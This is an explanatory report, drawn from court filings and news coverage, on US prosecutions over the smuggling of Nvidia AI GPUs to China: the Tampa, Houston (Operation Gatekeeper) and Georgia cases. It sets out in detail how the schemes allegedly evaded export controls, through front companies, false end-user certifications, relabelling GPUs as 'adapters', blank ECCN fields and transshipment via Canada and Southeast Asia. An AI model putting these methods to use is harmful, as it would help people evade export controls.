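# How Nvidia GPUs were smuggled to China, according to Homeland Security Investigations cases

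## The export rules and the cases HSI worked on

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export Nvidia's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics and now used to train and run AI models. Chinese buyers kept seeking them, and US prosecutors have charged several groups of people with sending GPUs to China without a licence, or trying to. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, took part in at least three of the investigations. One led to charges in Tampa, Florida, another, Operation Gatekeeper, is before a federal court in Houston, and a third led to charges in Georgia in March 2026.

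The Tampa and Houston cases involve three Nvidia GPU models, the A100 and the newer, faster H100 and H200. Some buyers get these GPUs individually, but manufacturers often mount several, typically eight, on a circuit board called a baseboard, which goes into a server.

### Which GPUs need a licence, and for where

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules and decides on licence applications with advice from other agencies. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit that a BIS special agent swore in the Houston case, briefly explains how the rules apply to Nvidia hardware.

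Every item on the Commerce Department's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) based on its technical characteristics. H100 and H200 GPUs, H200 baseboards and eight-GPU A100 baseboards fall under 4A090.a. A single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory falls under 3A090.a, and certain Super Micro servers fitted with A100 baseboards fall under 5A002.z. An exporter needs a BIS licence to send any of this hardware to mainland China or Hong Kong, even when the GPU is built into a larger machine.

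The first of BIS's two rules took effect on 7 October 2022, with the stated aim of keeping advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, intelligence work and surveillance. Nvidia then developed GPUs specifically for the Chinese market. BIS's second rule, released on 25 October 2023 and effective from 17 November, extended the controls to more Nvidia products, including those GPUs. According to Fox, the controls cover a chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its "performance density" is also at least 5.92. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area. The density test keeps makers from escaping the rule with small, efficient chips that buyers could use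 in larger numbers.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its ECCN, destination, intended use and end user, meaning the party that will run the hardware rather than the firms that buy, store or forward it. During the period of these cases, an exporter could send the same GPU to a customer in Taiwan or Thailand without a licence, according to Fox. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said the same of Malaysia and Singapore. The Commerce Department did not announce licence requirements for Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and two other countries until November 2026, and it made an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

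That freedom applied only to GPUs that stayed in the country they were sent to. The regulations also cover re-export, the shipment of controlled goods from one foreign country to another, so a GPU sold lawfully to a company in Bangkok still needed a licence to go on to Shenzhen. But once the GPU was abroad, the US government was far less able to track it.

At the time of export, the government relies largely on the exporter for information about a shipment. The exporter or its freight forwarder must file Electronic Export Information, usually called the export declaration, for any shipment worth $2,500 or more and for goods of any value that need a licence. The declaration states what the goods are, who is sending them and who will receive them. Someone who wants to ship H200s to China without a licence therefore has to lie about the goods or their destination, or file no declaration.

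### The offences and the agencies

Prosecutors can charge one shipment in several ways. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) makes it an offence to break the export rules, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause someone else to, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The smuggling statute has a maximum of ten years and also covers people who only buy, conceal, sell or help to move goods, if they know that someone intends to export them illegally. In the Houston case, Fox's complaint accuses one defendant, Benlin Yuan, of conspiring to violate ECRA, while *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), by another BIS agent, accuses Fanyue Gong of conspiracy and smuggling.

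Lying on an export declaration, or knowingly failing to file one, is a separate crime. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, listed "unlawful export of information" among the charges against the third Houston defendant, Alan Hao Hsu. This probably refers to the false-declaration offence, which Fox puts under the heading "Unlawful Export Information Activities" and which does not involve sending secrets abroad.

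The Tampa charges include money laundering, again with a maximum of 20 years per count. Under US law, this covers sending money into the country to promote certain offences, as well as hiding the proceeds of crime. A payment from a Chinese buyer can therefore count even if the buyer earned the money honestly.

HSI, part of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates cross-border crime, including the smuggling of goods out of the country. BIS, not HSI, writes the export rules and grants licences, and its Office of Export Enforcement has its own agents and can detain shipments. The FBI works on these cases as part of its counterintelligence role, which is to counter foreign governments' efforts to obtain US secrets and technology. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the investigative arm of the Defense Department's inspector general, is concerned with technology that has military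 uses.

In practice the agencies work the same cases, and the Justice Department credits them jointly without specifying which did what. BIS took many of the specific steps described in the Houston filings. It detained the GPUs, moved them to a government-controlled building and sent out the detention notice. Fox mentions HSI as a fellow investigator and a source of information. HSI worked on all three cases but did not necessarily lead them. The division of duties also doesn't always determine which agency is brought in. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports, based on insiders' accounts, that Commerce Department investigators turned to the FBI after chip-smuggling cases stalled inside their own department.

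### How far to trust the documents

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the prosecution, and some of the documents are stronger evidence than others. Press releases are unsworn, and prosecutors write them to present their case to the public. An indictment shows that a grand jury, which normally hears only the government's side, found probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. An agent's affidavit is sworn and usually far more detailed, but it is also meant only to establish probable cause. Fox states in his affidavit that he has not included everything he knows. He relies in part on an employee of Yuan's company who agreed to provide information, and on translations of messages written in Mandarin.

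Hsu admitted the offence by pleading guilty, so the facts he accepted in his plea agreement are the firmest in any of the three cases. His admissions do not establish what Yuan or Gong knew, however, and a defendant who pleads guilty usually hopes for a lighter sentence.

The Justice Department does not always clearly separate allegations from established facts. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the department's national announcement of the Houston case, states as fact that Hsu and others falsified shipping paperwork. The local version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, says they "allegedly" did so, although Hsu had already pleaded guilty. It also says that a criminal complaint is "not evidence".

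### The three cases

The four defendants in the Tampa case are Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen of Tampa, Cham Li of San Leandro, California, and Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama. Agents arrested them in November 2025. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege a conspiracy that began in September 2023. They say the buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real-estate transaction. Two of the four shipments allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Ho faces the most charges, including four ECRA counts, three smuggling counts and nine money laundering counts. Li and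 Chen each face one ECRA count and one smuggling count in addition to the conspiracy charges. HSI, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS investigated.

BIS, HSI and the FBI carried out Operation Gatekeeper, which has led to guilty pleas by Hsu and his company, Hao Global, the buyer of the GPUs. On 10 October 2025 they pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. A March 2026 article in The Wire China reported his plea but no sentence.

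Yuan, who headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing information technology company, and Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors accuse Gong of directing workers who relabelled GPUs in warehouses around New York. According to Fox, Yuan joined the conspiracy only around 21 May 2025, after BIS had detained the GPUs at a New Jersey warehouse. Fox accuses him of helping to arrange an inspection of those goods, working on a false story to get them released, and helping to store and export a separate batch.

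Their trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026, but a change in government policy complicated the case. Hours after prosecutors announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China. Lawyers for one of the two men argued that records of Trump's deliberations might help prove their client innocent. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over non-public White House material and indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged and that nobody had a licence for such sales when the alleged scheme took place in 2025. The second argument seems legally stronger, since a later change in policy does not license earlier sales. On 15 June, Hoyt withdrew the demand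 and delayed the trial in the same order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

In the Georgia case, prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta of conspiring, from about May 2023, to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and divert them to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, English ordered 750 servers from a California company in October 2023, 600 of them with a controlled chip, and tried to order another 500 in April 2024. Neither deal went through, and no hardware moved. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The Justice Department credits BIS, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, HSI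 and the FBI.

Some of these defendants' cases may have advanced by December 2026. EconoTimes reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling excluding key evidence across five prosecutions with 14 defendants. Its article covers the Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles cases and one involving Super Micro Computer, but does not link the evidence ruling to any of them. Hoyt's June orders do not fit that description because they concerned what prosecutors had to disclose to the defence, not what a jury may hear.

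Larger prosecutions have followed. Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw denies helping to divert servers worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a San Gabriel Valley technology company.

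### What the sums measure

The amounts in the headlines suggest a ranking of the cases by size, but they count different things.

| Case | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | At least $160 million | Value of GPUs exported or that the group attempted to export |
| Houston | More than $50 million | Wire transfers from China to Hsu and Hao Global |
| Houston | More than $50 million | Nvidia hardware and cash that the government seized |
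| Tampa | More than $3.89 million | Wire transfers from China to the alleged conspirators |
| Georgia | About $170 million | Price of the October 2023 order |
| Georgia | More than $20 million | Part payment for that order |

The $160 million in the Houston case is the Justice Department's total for completed and attempted exports combined, so it doesn't show how much reached China. According to The Wire China, the figure matches the price of the more than 7,000 GPUs that Hsu at first agreed to buy. Fox puts Hao Global's purchases from its main supplier at $60 million or more.

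The Tampa figure of $3.89 million is money received, and the Justice Department's announcement did not give the hardware's value. Houston's wire transfers were about thirteen times Tampa's. Dividing Houston's $160 million by the Tampa figure gives a ratio of about forty, but that does not compare wire transfers with wire transfers. Georgia has the largest figure in the table, for an order that nobody completed.

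## Front companies and false end-user declarations

Prosecutors say the Chinese buyers in these cases hid their involvement to avoid the licence requirement, while companies with American or Thai names and addresses placed the orders. Those companies had to seem like plausible customers and give the seller a destination for the GPUs.

### Four kinds of intermediary

Court filings and news reports use "front", "shell" and "straw purchaser" loosely, sometimes for the same firm. The companies did different jobs, though.

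According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ho and Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, a front company that bought GPUs for export under the name of a property firm.

Hao Global acted as a straw purchaser for buyers in China, meaning that it bought goods in its own name and kept theirs out of the paperwork. KEDT quotes a description of it as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". That description is fair, but Hao Global also placed orders, received money and paid a supplier.

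According to Fox, two Colorado companies in the Houston case were shell companies, with names and addresses but no visible business. Export declarations from March 2025 onwards listed one of them as the US party behind a series of shipments to Canada. Agents who visited its address found a co-working space where nobody knew of the company, and they could find no valid bank account or business activity. The contact person on its shipping documents worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. Even so, an invoice shows the Colorado company selling 23 "adapter" items, which agents believe were GPUs, to a Hong Kong logistics company.

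In May 2025, after BIS had removed about $30 million worth of GPUs and servers from a New Jersey warehouse, the other Colorado company sent the warehouse's owner a demand letter claiming the goods. A man who worked for a law firm in China and said he was the company's attorney later waited outside the building where BIS was holding them.

A real business can also lend its name, staff or premises. Yuan headed a Virginia firm that provides data-centre and IT services, which The Wire China identifies as Asiacom Americas. The complaint accuses Yuan but not the firm. Fox alleges that at least four of the firm's employees went to inspect the detained hardware on behalf of the Hong Kong logistics company. He also alleges that the firm's office in Sterling, Virginia, held a separate batch of 85 A100s, and that a bill of lading listed the firm as the shipper.

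The Sterling office would have looked like a real business to a visitor, with people at work and GPUs that a data-centre contractor might well own. But its employees could also expose the scheme. One of them told agents about the 85 A100s, photographed the boxes and later sent a picture of the bill of lading. Agents followed the shipment to New Jersey.

### The Janford purchases

The Tampa indictment gives the defendants separate roles. It alleges that Ho, Chen and Li looked for GPU customers in China, and that orders then went through Janford and another US company, which the indictment does not name (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China* (Hurtado, Eastland and Herszenhorn) reports that the Chinese buyers placed these orders.

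Ho and other unnamed people then allegedly bought the hardware from US vendors, including Raymond and a second company that the indictment does not name. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the defendants "made" nearly $4 million, but the Justice Department describes the $3.89 million wired from China as funding. Much of the money presumably went to the vendors, and neither account includes the defendants' profit.

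The Justice Department alleges that the defendants falsified documents, created fake contracts and lied about where the GPUs were going. It doesn't quote the contracts or say whom they named as end users. FOX 13 reports that the hardware went to other front companies in Malaysia and Thailand, which Janford could have listed as foreign customers on its forms.

Janford was an unconvincing buyer. FOX 13 describes its address, in an office building at a busy Tampa intersection, as phony. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked why a property company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. Ho may have noticed the mismatch himself. In May 2025, after the first two shipments had gone out, he tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how investigators first noticed Janford.

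Raymond's Alabama company is harder to classify. Gerut reports that the indictment describes it as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, with Raymond as its chief executive and sole owner. His LinkedIn profile described a company called Bitworks as a certified Nvidia partner. Such a firm has an ordinary reason to hold and sell GPUs, so it was not a front, nor was it buying for Janford under a false name.

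Prosecutors say Raymond supplied the GPUs for illegal export as part of the conspiracy. The accusation depends on what he knew, because if he believed Janford was an honest customer, Janford deceived him. An order for data-centre hardware from a property company should have made any distributor curious, but that alone doesn't prove he knew where the hardware was going. He faces two export-control counts to Ho's four, and since there were four alleged shipments, prosecutors may be linking him to only two of them.

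### The Hao Global purchases

Hsu, who has admitted the Houston purchases, founded Hao Global in November 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024, when he began buying GPUs, working from a vacant office suite in Sugar Land, near Houston, according to Covering Katy News. Companies in China that wanted GPUs sent him business leads, according to court documents cited in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

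Hao Global first agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160 million, or just under $23,000 per GPU, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

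The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Hsu flew to North Carolina on 12 November to inspect the hardware, and it left the country later that month.

The second order was much larger, at $55.6 million for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards. BIS agents stopped those in Atlanta on 24 February, and CyberScoop reports that the shipping information was wrong.

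The two orders total $66.4 million, consistent with Fox's figure of at least $60 million. Covering Katy News reports that Hao Global actually paid $53 million. That is close to the sum wired to it from China, so the buyers seem to have financed nearly all of its purchases. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of GPUs reached China.

Most of the money moved indirectly. According to The Wire China, two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Click2Houston reports that the layers of transactions served to hide where the funds came from. Fortune Global's $1.5 million deposit was not layered in this way, and it gave investigators a direct link between Fortune Global and Hao Global.

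Even Fortune Global may not have been the end user. The Wire China traced its website registration to an email address at Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and found filings in which a supplier called Fortune Global a Shengda subsidiary. In O'Neill's affidavit, one of the people arranging the relabelling refers to a "client group chat" whose name includes that of the Hong Kong logistics company. Logistics companies usually move hardware for others, and neither affidavit identifies a data centre or laboratory that would have run the GPUs.

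### What an end-user declaration is for

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. A North Carolina company that sells to a Texas company isn't exporting, so it doesn't need an export licence or declaration. If the customer plans to send the goods abroad, the seller will find out only if it asks.

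An end-user certification is a signed statement in which the customer names the end user, and usually the country and purpose too. The seller can then check the name, or refuse the order if the country is China. The signature also makes it harder for the customer to claim later that they weren't told the rules. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the products had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export, according to Covering Katy News.

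He then gave Lenovo false end users for both orders. For the first, he told its compliance team that the GPUs were for a user in the United States. For the second, he named an artificial intelligence company in Thailand. Neither destination required a licence. Any export would have contradicted the first claim, but a shipment to Southeast Asia would have looked normal for a Thai customer.

### The cover story drafted in June 2025

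Hsu lied about the end user before he received the goods. Fox's affidavit also describes people who allegedly invented an end user after BIS already had the hardware.

On 3 June 2025, BIS sent a notice about the New Jersey goods to the attorney who had been waiting outside the warehouse. The next day, Yuan met online with two senior employees of his company's Beijing parent. On 5 June, one of them circulated a document titled "Equipment Procurement Framework", which set out several possible supply chains for hardware that had already been bought. In one, a Singapore company bought the hardware from a US supplier and sold it to the second Colorado company, which leased it to Yuan's company. Another version added a sublease to a different US business.

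A day later, a participant whom Fox does not identify told a group chat that Yuan's company might "absorb the shipment" and that someone would have to redo parts of the compliance paperwork. For end users and purposes, the participant said to list GPU modules and loose H200 cards as spare stock for maintenance in the United States, and servers as rented computing power for simulations in fields that included electric vehicles, healthcare and social media. None of these entries named a company as the end user. According to the group's timeline, the purchase orders dated from 3 March to 7 May, so the entries were drafted at least a month after the purchases.

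The timeline came from another document that the same Beijing employee posted on 6 June, which also listed unresolved problems. One was whether Yuan's company should claim to have bought the goods from the Colorado company or the Singapore one. The document described the Colorado company as a shell that could not survive close scrutiny by BIS, and suggested building it a simple website if the group chose it. Naming the Singapore company might lead BIS to its bank records. The group also lacked the correspondence that a real sale would have produced, and planned to fill in contracts, purchase orders and invoices once it chose a "path of transaction".

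According to the document, none of the group's versions could explain 29 motherboards and 100 H200 cards that belonged to "another owner". Agents had found an invoice in the warehouse for 100 H200s that listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination. These may be the same cards, although Fox does not make the connection.

Yuan replied in a voice message on 7 June that if the group switched the customer to his company, the dates on some documents would be wrong. He asked whether the manipulation wouldn't be "quite obvious" and said the authorities would have doubts. Fox takes this to mean that the inconsistencies would reveal that Yuan's company was not the real customer.

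The message shows that Yuan understood what his colleagues were proposing, but it's less clear whether he objected to lying or only thought this lie was unconvincing. On 28 May he had asked what the Hong Kong company's relationship to the goods was, and said that the reply should be "based on the facts". His lawyers can cite that in his defence. Fox alleges that Yuan directed the discussions about the story, but in the June messages Fox quotes, other people write the drafts and Yuan comments on them. Fox does not say that anyone sent the drafts to BIS.

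### The Georgia order and why it failed

The Georgia defendants allegedly had signed certifications ready from the start but got no hardware. The Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* quotes messages from a group chat called "GPU Partnership", starting in June 2023. Kelly told English that the seller needed more details about his company, such as its customers and revenue, and pointed out that CDW, a large US technology reseller, had a good website and published earnings reports. English answered that he had faked such material weeks earlier. The following month, Zheng messaged the group about what the chips were worth in China.

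English placed the October 2023 order for 750 servers in the name of a Thai company and signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country with heightened export requirements. He made a partial payment of more than $20 million in January 2024.

That month he also asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the seller's email thread about a coming compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. It replied that US companies could not sell to businesses or end users with headquarters in China.

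In early February, Nvidia conducted its own review but could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through. The Justice Department doesn't explicitly say that the failed check ended the deal, and it doesn't say what happened to the $20 million. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers failed the company's checks and received no GPUs.

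English allegedly tried to buy from the same seller again in April, in the name of a second Thai company. This time he signed an "End User Certification" that named it as the user. That deal also failed, though prosecutors do not explain why.

Between the two attempts, the defendants looked for partners. In March 2024 Kelly sent Zheng a draft message inviting people to find customers or to act as a "pass through partner" for buyers in China, in effect a straw purchaser. Zheng told him in capital letters not to mention China, because it would draw the US government's attention. Kelly said he had already told others something similar. Zheng replied that they were only talking and that nobody could use it as evidence. If the messages are genuine, they are the strongest evidence in the announcement that the defendants knew the Thai end users were false.

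The warning signs were easier to see in the Tampa case, because anyone who looked up Janford would have found that the company buying data-centre hardware was a property business. The announcement of the Georgia case includes nothing suspicious about the Thai companies' names or stated business. The warning signs there appeared when the people handling the order turned out to have no evident connection to the buyer, and when the chip maker tried to confirm that the buyer would use the servers.

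The cases also differed in whether the sellers were allegedly involved. Prosecutors say that at least one of Janford's suppliers was part of the conspiracy, so he would have had no reason to question his customer. The Georgia defendants needed approval from two companies outside the scheme, and either company could refuse to supply the servers without proof that they were going to China.

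## Relabelled hardware and routes through third countries

The Houston filings give the most detail on how GPUs got from the United States to China after a front company or straw purchaser had obtained them, because agents watched some of this happen. Fox alleges that the group put false labels on the hardware, misdescribed it in export declarations and left out its ECCN.

### Labels, descriptions and missing codes

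False labels replace Nvidia's name with an unfamiliar brand, which deceives customs officers and others who handle the goods. A label over the barcode also makes it harder to trace a board to the company that sold it.

Exporters file their declarations through a system run by US Customs and Border Protection. Officers can't open every box and often see only the paperwork, so a false, dull description lowers the chance of an inspection. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared a series of shipments as an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". Click2Houston reports that the Houston group also used "computer servers", a more accurate description that still leaves out the GPUs.

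If an exporter enters 4A090.a in the ECCN field and names China as the destination, the declaration itself shows that the shipment needs a licence. The New York company left the field blank in all its adapter filings and entered "no license required". Fox treats the blank field as a sign of possible diversion. A blank field is weak evidence by itself, since many ordinary goods are not on the control list and have no specific code.

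These filings gave Canada as the destination, and exporters did not need a licence to send H200s there. The group could have declared the GPUs truthfully and still written "no license required". But a truthful declaration would have shown the government that valuable AI hardware was going to a freight building in Toronto, and an official might have asked who was going to use it.

O'Neill notes that false labels make it easier to file a false declaration. An officer who compared a box labelled "adapters" with a declaration for adapters would find that they matched.

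### Gong's labelling crews

Gong is a former IBM engineer whose company provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses, according to The Wire China. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired "engineers", supposedly to test and inspect GPUs, and sent them to warehouses to relabel the hardware.

Much of this account comes from one of the workers, whom agents arrested on 29 May 2025 for entering the country illegally. He said he had done four or five jobs for Gong, who paid him in cash or by cheque and let him use his car. The false labels were always at the warehouse when he arrived. Another worker, who had since returned to China, had trained him.

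On 2 April, Gong added this worker to a group chat whose Mandarin name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April, a user named "4.32" asked for a GPU's measurements so that two labels would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. Someone replied with a photograph of a measuring tape against the hardware. That evening, a member reported that the crew had finished 60 units, which O'Neill takes to be baseboards. A photograph from 7 May shows a baseboard with eight labels reading "SANDKYAN". Agents searched for a company or brand of that name and found none.

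The worker said Gong never told him what the relabelling was for. He suspected that "it was not a good thing" because he had seen videos on Chinese platforms about the export restrictions. Gong does not mention exports or China in any of his messages in the affidavit, which may help his defence, since the smuggling charge depends on what he knew. But Gong also belonged to a second chat, whose name combined the Hong Kong logistics company's name with "New York Equipment Label Changing Service", and it is hard to think of an honest reason to cover Nvidia's name with an invented one.

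### The New Jersey warehouse

The crews worked in warehouses of a US logistics company that stored and packed freight for a logistics firm in China. A representative of the US company told agents that the Chinese firm's orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. After the engineers finished, trucks took the goods to the New York shipping company that filed the adapter declarations.

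The representative had seen Nvidia's name on the hardware and gave agents photographs of it. In an interview on 10 May 2025, the representative said that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse, 26 more were on their way and two engineers were coming on 12 May. The Wire China says it is unclear who first tipped off the agents. It may have been the representative, because Fox gives the same date for the tip and the interview.

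An undercover agent spent about an hour at the warehouse on 12 May and watched two men put SANDKYAN labels on Nvidia baseboards. One of them, the worker whom agents later arrested, told him in Mandarin that they had to cover all the original labels for "export purposes". When the agent asked about the export problems, the man said they should not discuss them. The agent said he had thought they were there to test the products, and the man replied that the products had no problems. Both affidavits say the logistics company leased the warehouse, although CyberScoop describes it as managed by Gong's company.

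The agent returned with a colleague the next day. Someone had taped over the boxes' anti-tampering seals and added labels for an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan, with new serial numbers and QR codes. Five days before this second visit, "4.32" had circulated the wording for a label that gave the origin as China. BIS removed all the GPUs on the day of the visit, while "4.32" was still posting instructions for the next orders.

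The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods. Members of the second chat asked the worker for surveillance footage and the vehicles' number plates. On 20 May, the agent began exchanging messages with a man who appeared to be in China and whom Fox links to the Hong Kong company. The agent did not correct the mistake, and the man agreed to pay $1 million for the goods. He wanted an inspection first, said a US company would send the money, and asked the agent to make up an invoice to justify the payment.

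Yuan's alleged role began when an executive at his company's Beijing parent called the Hong Kong company a "best friend" and asked him to help. Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors. On 23 May, one of the organisers asked him to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or say where the goods were going, and he replied "Alright".

The inspectors came on 27 May with instructions in English and Mandarin. These included photographs of genuine Nvidia labels and of the relabelled baseboards, linking the false brand to the real one, presumably because the new labels had made the goods hard to recognise. After the count, the man sent screenshots of a $1 million transfer to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The agent confirmed that the money had arrived but said it was too late in the day to load the goods.

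Three lorries arrived the next morning, and BIS agents formally detained the hardware. A member of the organisers' chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone." Another executive at the Beijing parent drafted an answer for the inspectors to give if "DHS" contacted them. Fox thinks the group believed the Department of Homeland Security, HSI's parent department, had seized the goods.

Fox values the hardware at about $30.3 million. His inventory and the inspectors' list describe it differently, but the totals match if one pairs the entries as follows.

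| BIS inventory | Inspectors' list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards with eight GPUs each, or 728 GPUs | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 20 A100 baseboards with eight GPUs each, and 23 Nvidia baseboards of unknown model | 43 A100 modules |
| 14 boxes of ten H200 units | 14 cards |
| 6 Super Micro SuperServers and 25 Super Micro A+ servers with A100 baseboards | 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards |

Fox does not pair the entries himself, but if the pairing is right, the 23 unknown baseboards were A100s. The altered labels kept BIS from identifying them, so the relabelling partly worked even on agents who had the hardware.

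### Transshipment and lawful re-export

Transshipment means sending goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. It is normal in trade, and lawful if the exporter declares the final destination and gets any licence needed for it. A re-export is a separate, later shipment, as when a Thai data centre buys GPUs, uses them and then sells them abroad. This is also lawful if the seller gets any licence needed for the new destination or buyer.

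An exporter breaks the law if it knows that GPUs are going to China, has no licence and declares Thailand as their destination, even if the GPUs stop in Bangkok on the way. If the exporter believes that a Thai customer will keep the GPUs, but the customer secretly sends them to Shenzhen, the customer has evaded the rules, not the exporter. Shipping records can show where the GPUs went, but prosecutors usually need messages, payments or false documents to prove what the exporter knew.

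### The alleged routes

Gerut reports that the hardware in the Tampa case allegedly went from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two of the four shipments allegedly delivered 400 A100s, and agents stopped the last two. The U.S. Department of Justice does not say how they were stopped, or which country each shipment went through. It is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s in the stopped shipments, so the government may already have them, but it does not mention forfeiting the ten supercomputers.

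In November 2024, a courier collected Hao Global's first shipment of GPUs from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took it to New York, then flew it to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, according to The Wire China. Fox says shipping records show that Hao Global's GPUs also went through Malaysia.

After BIS stopped Hsu's next shipment in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, he turned to the warehouses around New York. The first adapter declaration followed on 12 March, and another load of Hao Global's GPUs reached one of the warehouses three days later. The Wire China counts five shipments that Gong's crews relabelled. The timing suggests the group added the relabelling because the Atlanta shipment failed, though Fox dates the wider conspiracy to November 2023 and says little about its methods before Hsu joined.

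The adapter declarations listed an air-freight facility near Toronto's international airport as the final destination, though such a facility forwards cargo and has no use for GPUs. Employees of the New York shipping company told agents that someone in Hong Kong was directing the shipments. Click2Houston reports that the group arranged to have the goods sent on from Canada to Hong Kong.

There is less evidence for this last leg than for the Singapore route. A bill of lading from March names the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of the 23 "adapters" that the first Colorado company sold it, but neither affidavit mentions anyone opening the boxes. Agents believed they held GPUs because the description matched other false descriptions. The Wire China says only that the Canadian shipments "likely" continued to China.

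In the Georgia case, the alleged plan was to ship the GPUs through Thailand. In October 2026, prosecutors alleged a similar mix of false paperwork and third-country shipments in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). That announcement quotes officials from the FBI, BIS and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service.

Several of these routes have since become harder to use. New licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries, which do not include Canada or Taiwan. The requirements also will not stop a shipment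 if the exporter labels the GPUs as adapters and nobody checks the contents.

### The 85 A100s

One small shipment combined the labels, descriptions and routes. On 17 May 2025, four days after the New Jersey goods disappeared, an executive at the Beijing parent company told Yuan that he was "doing a favor for a friend" and urgently needed a warehouse. Yuan sent him the address of his company's Virginia office. When asked about floor space the next day, Yuan replied, "GPU Servers? Storing for how long?" Fox can use this reply to argue that Yuan knew what kind of goods were coming.

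The employee who was informing agents reported on 28 May that the GPUs were in the office. The next day, a man linked to the Shenzhen technology company told him to cut the Nvidia labels off 85 packages, reseal the boxes and put new shipping marks on them. The employee asked the second Beijing executive whether he should answer in the group chat. The executive replied that Yuan "does not want that done" and was worried about problems.

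On its own, that could mean Yuan did not want him to answer in the chat. But the employee told agents he understood it to mean that Yuan had accepted the removal of the Nvidia labels but did not want fake ones, because they would look suspicious. Fox adopts this reading. If it is correct, Yuan saw that the disguise could itself become evidence, because a company that services data centres can have Nvidia boxes in its office without attracting attention but would struggle to explain boxes with a false brand.

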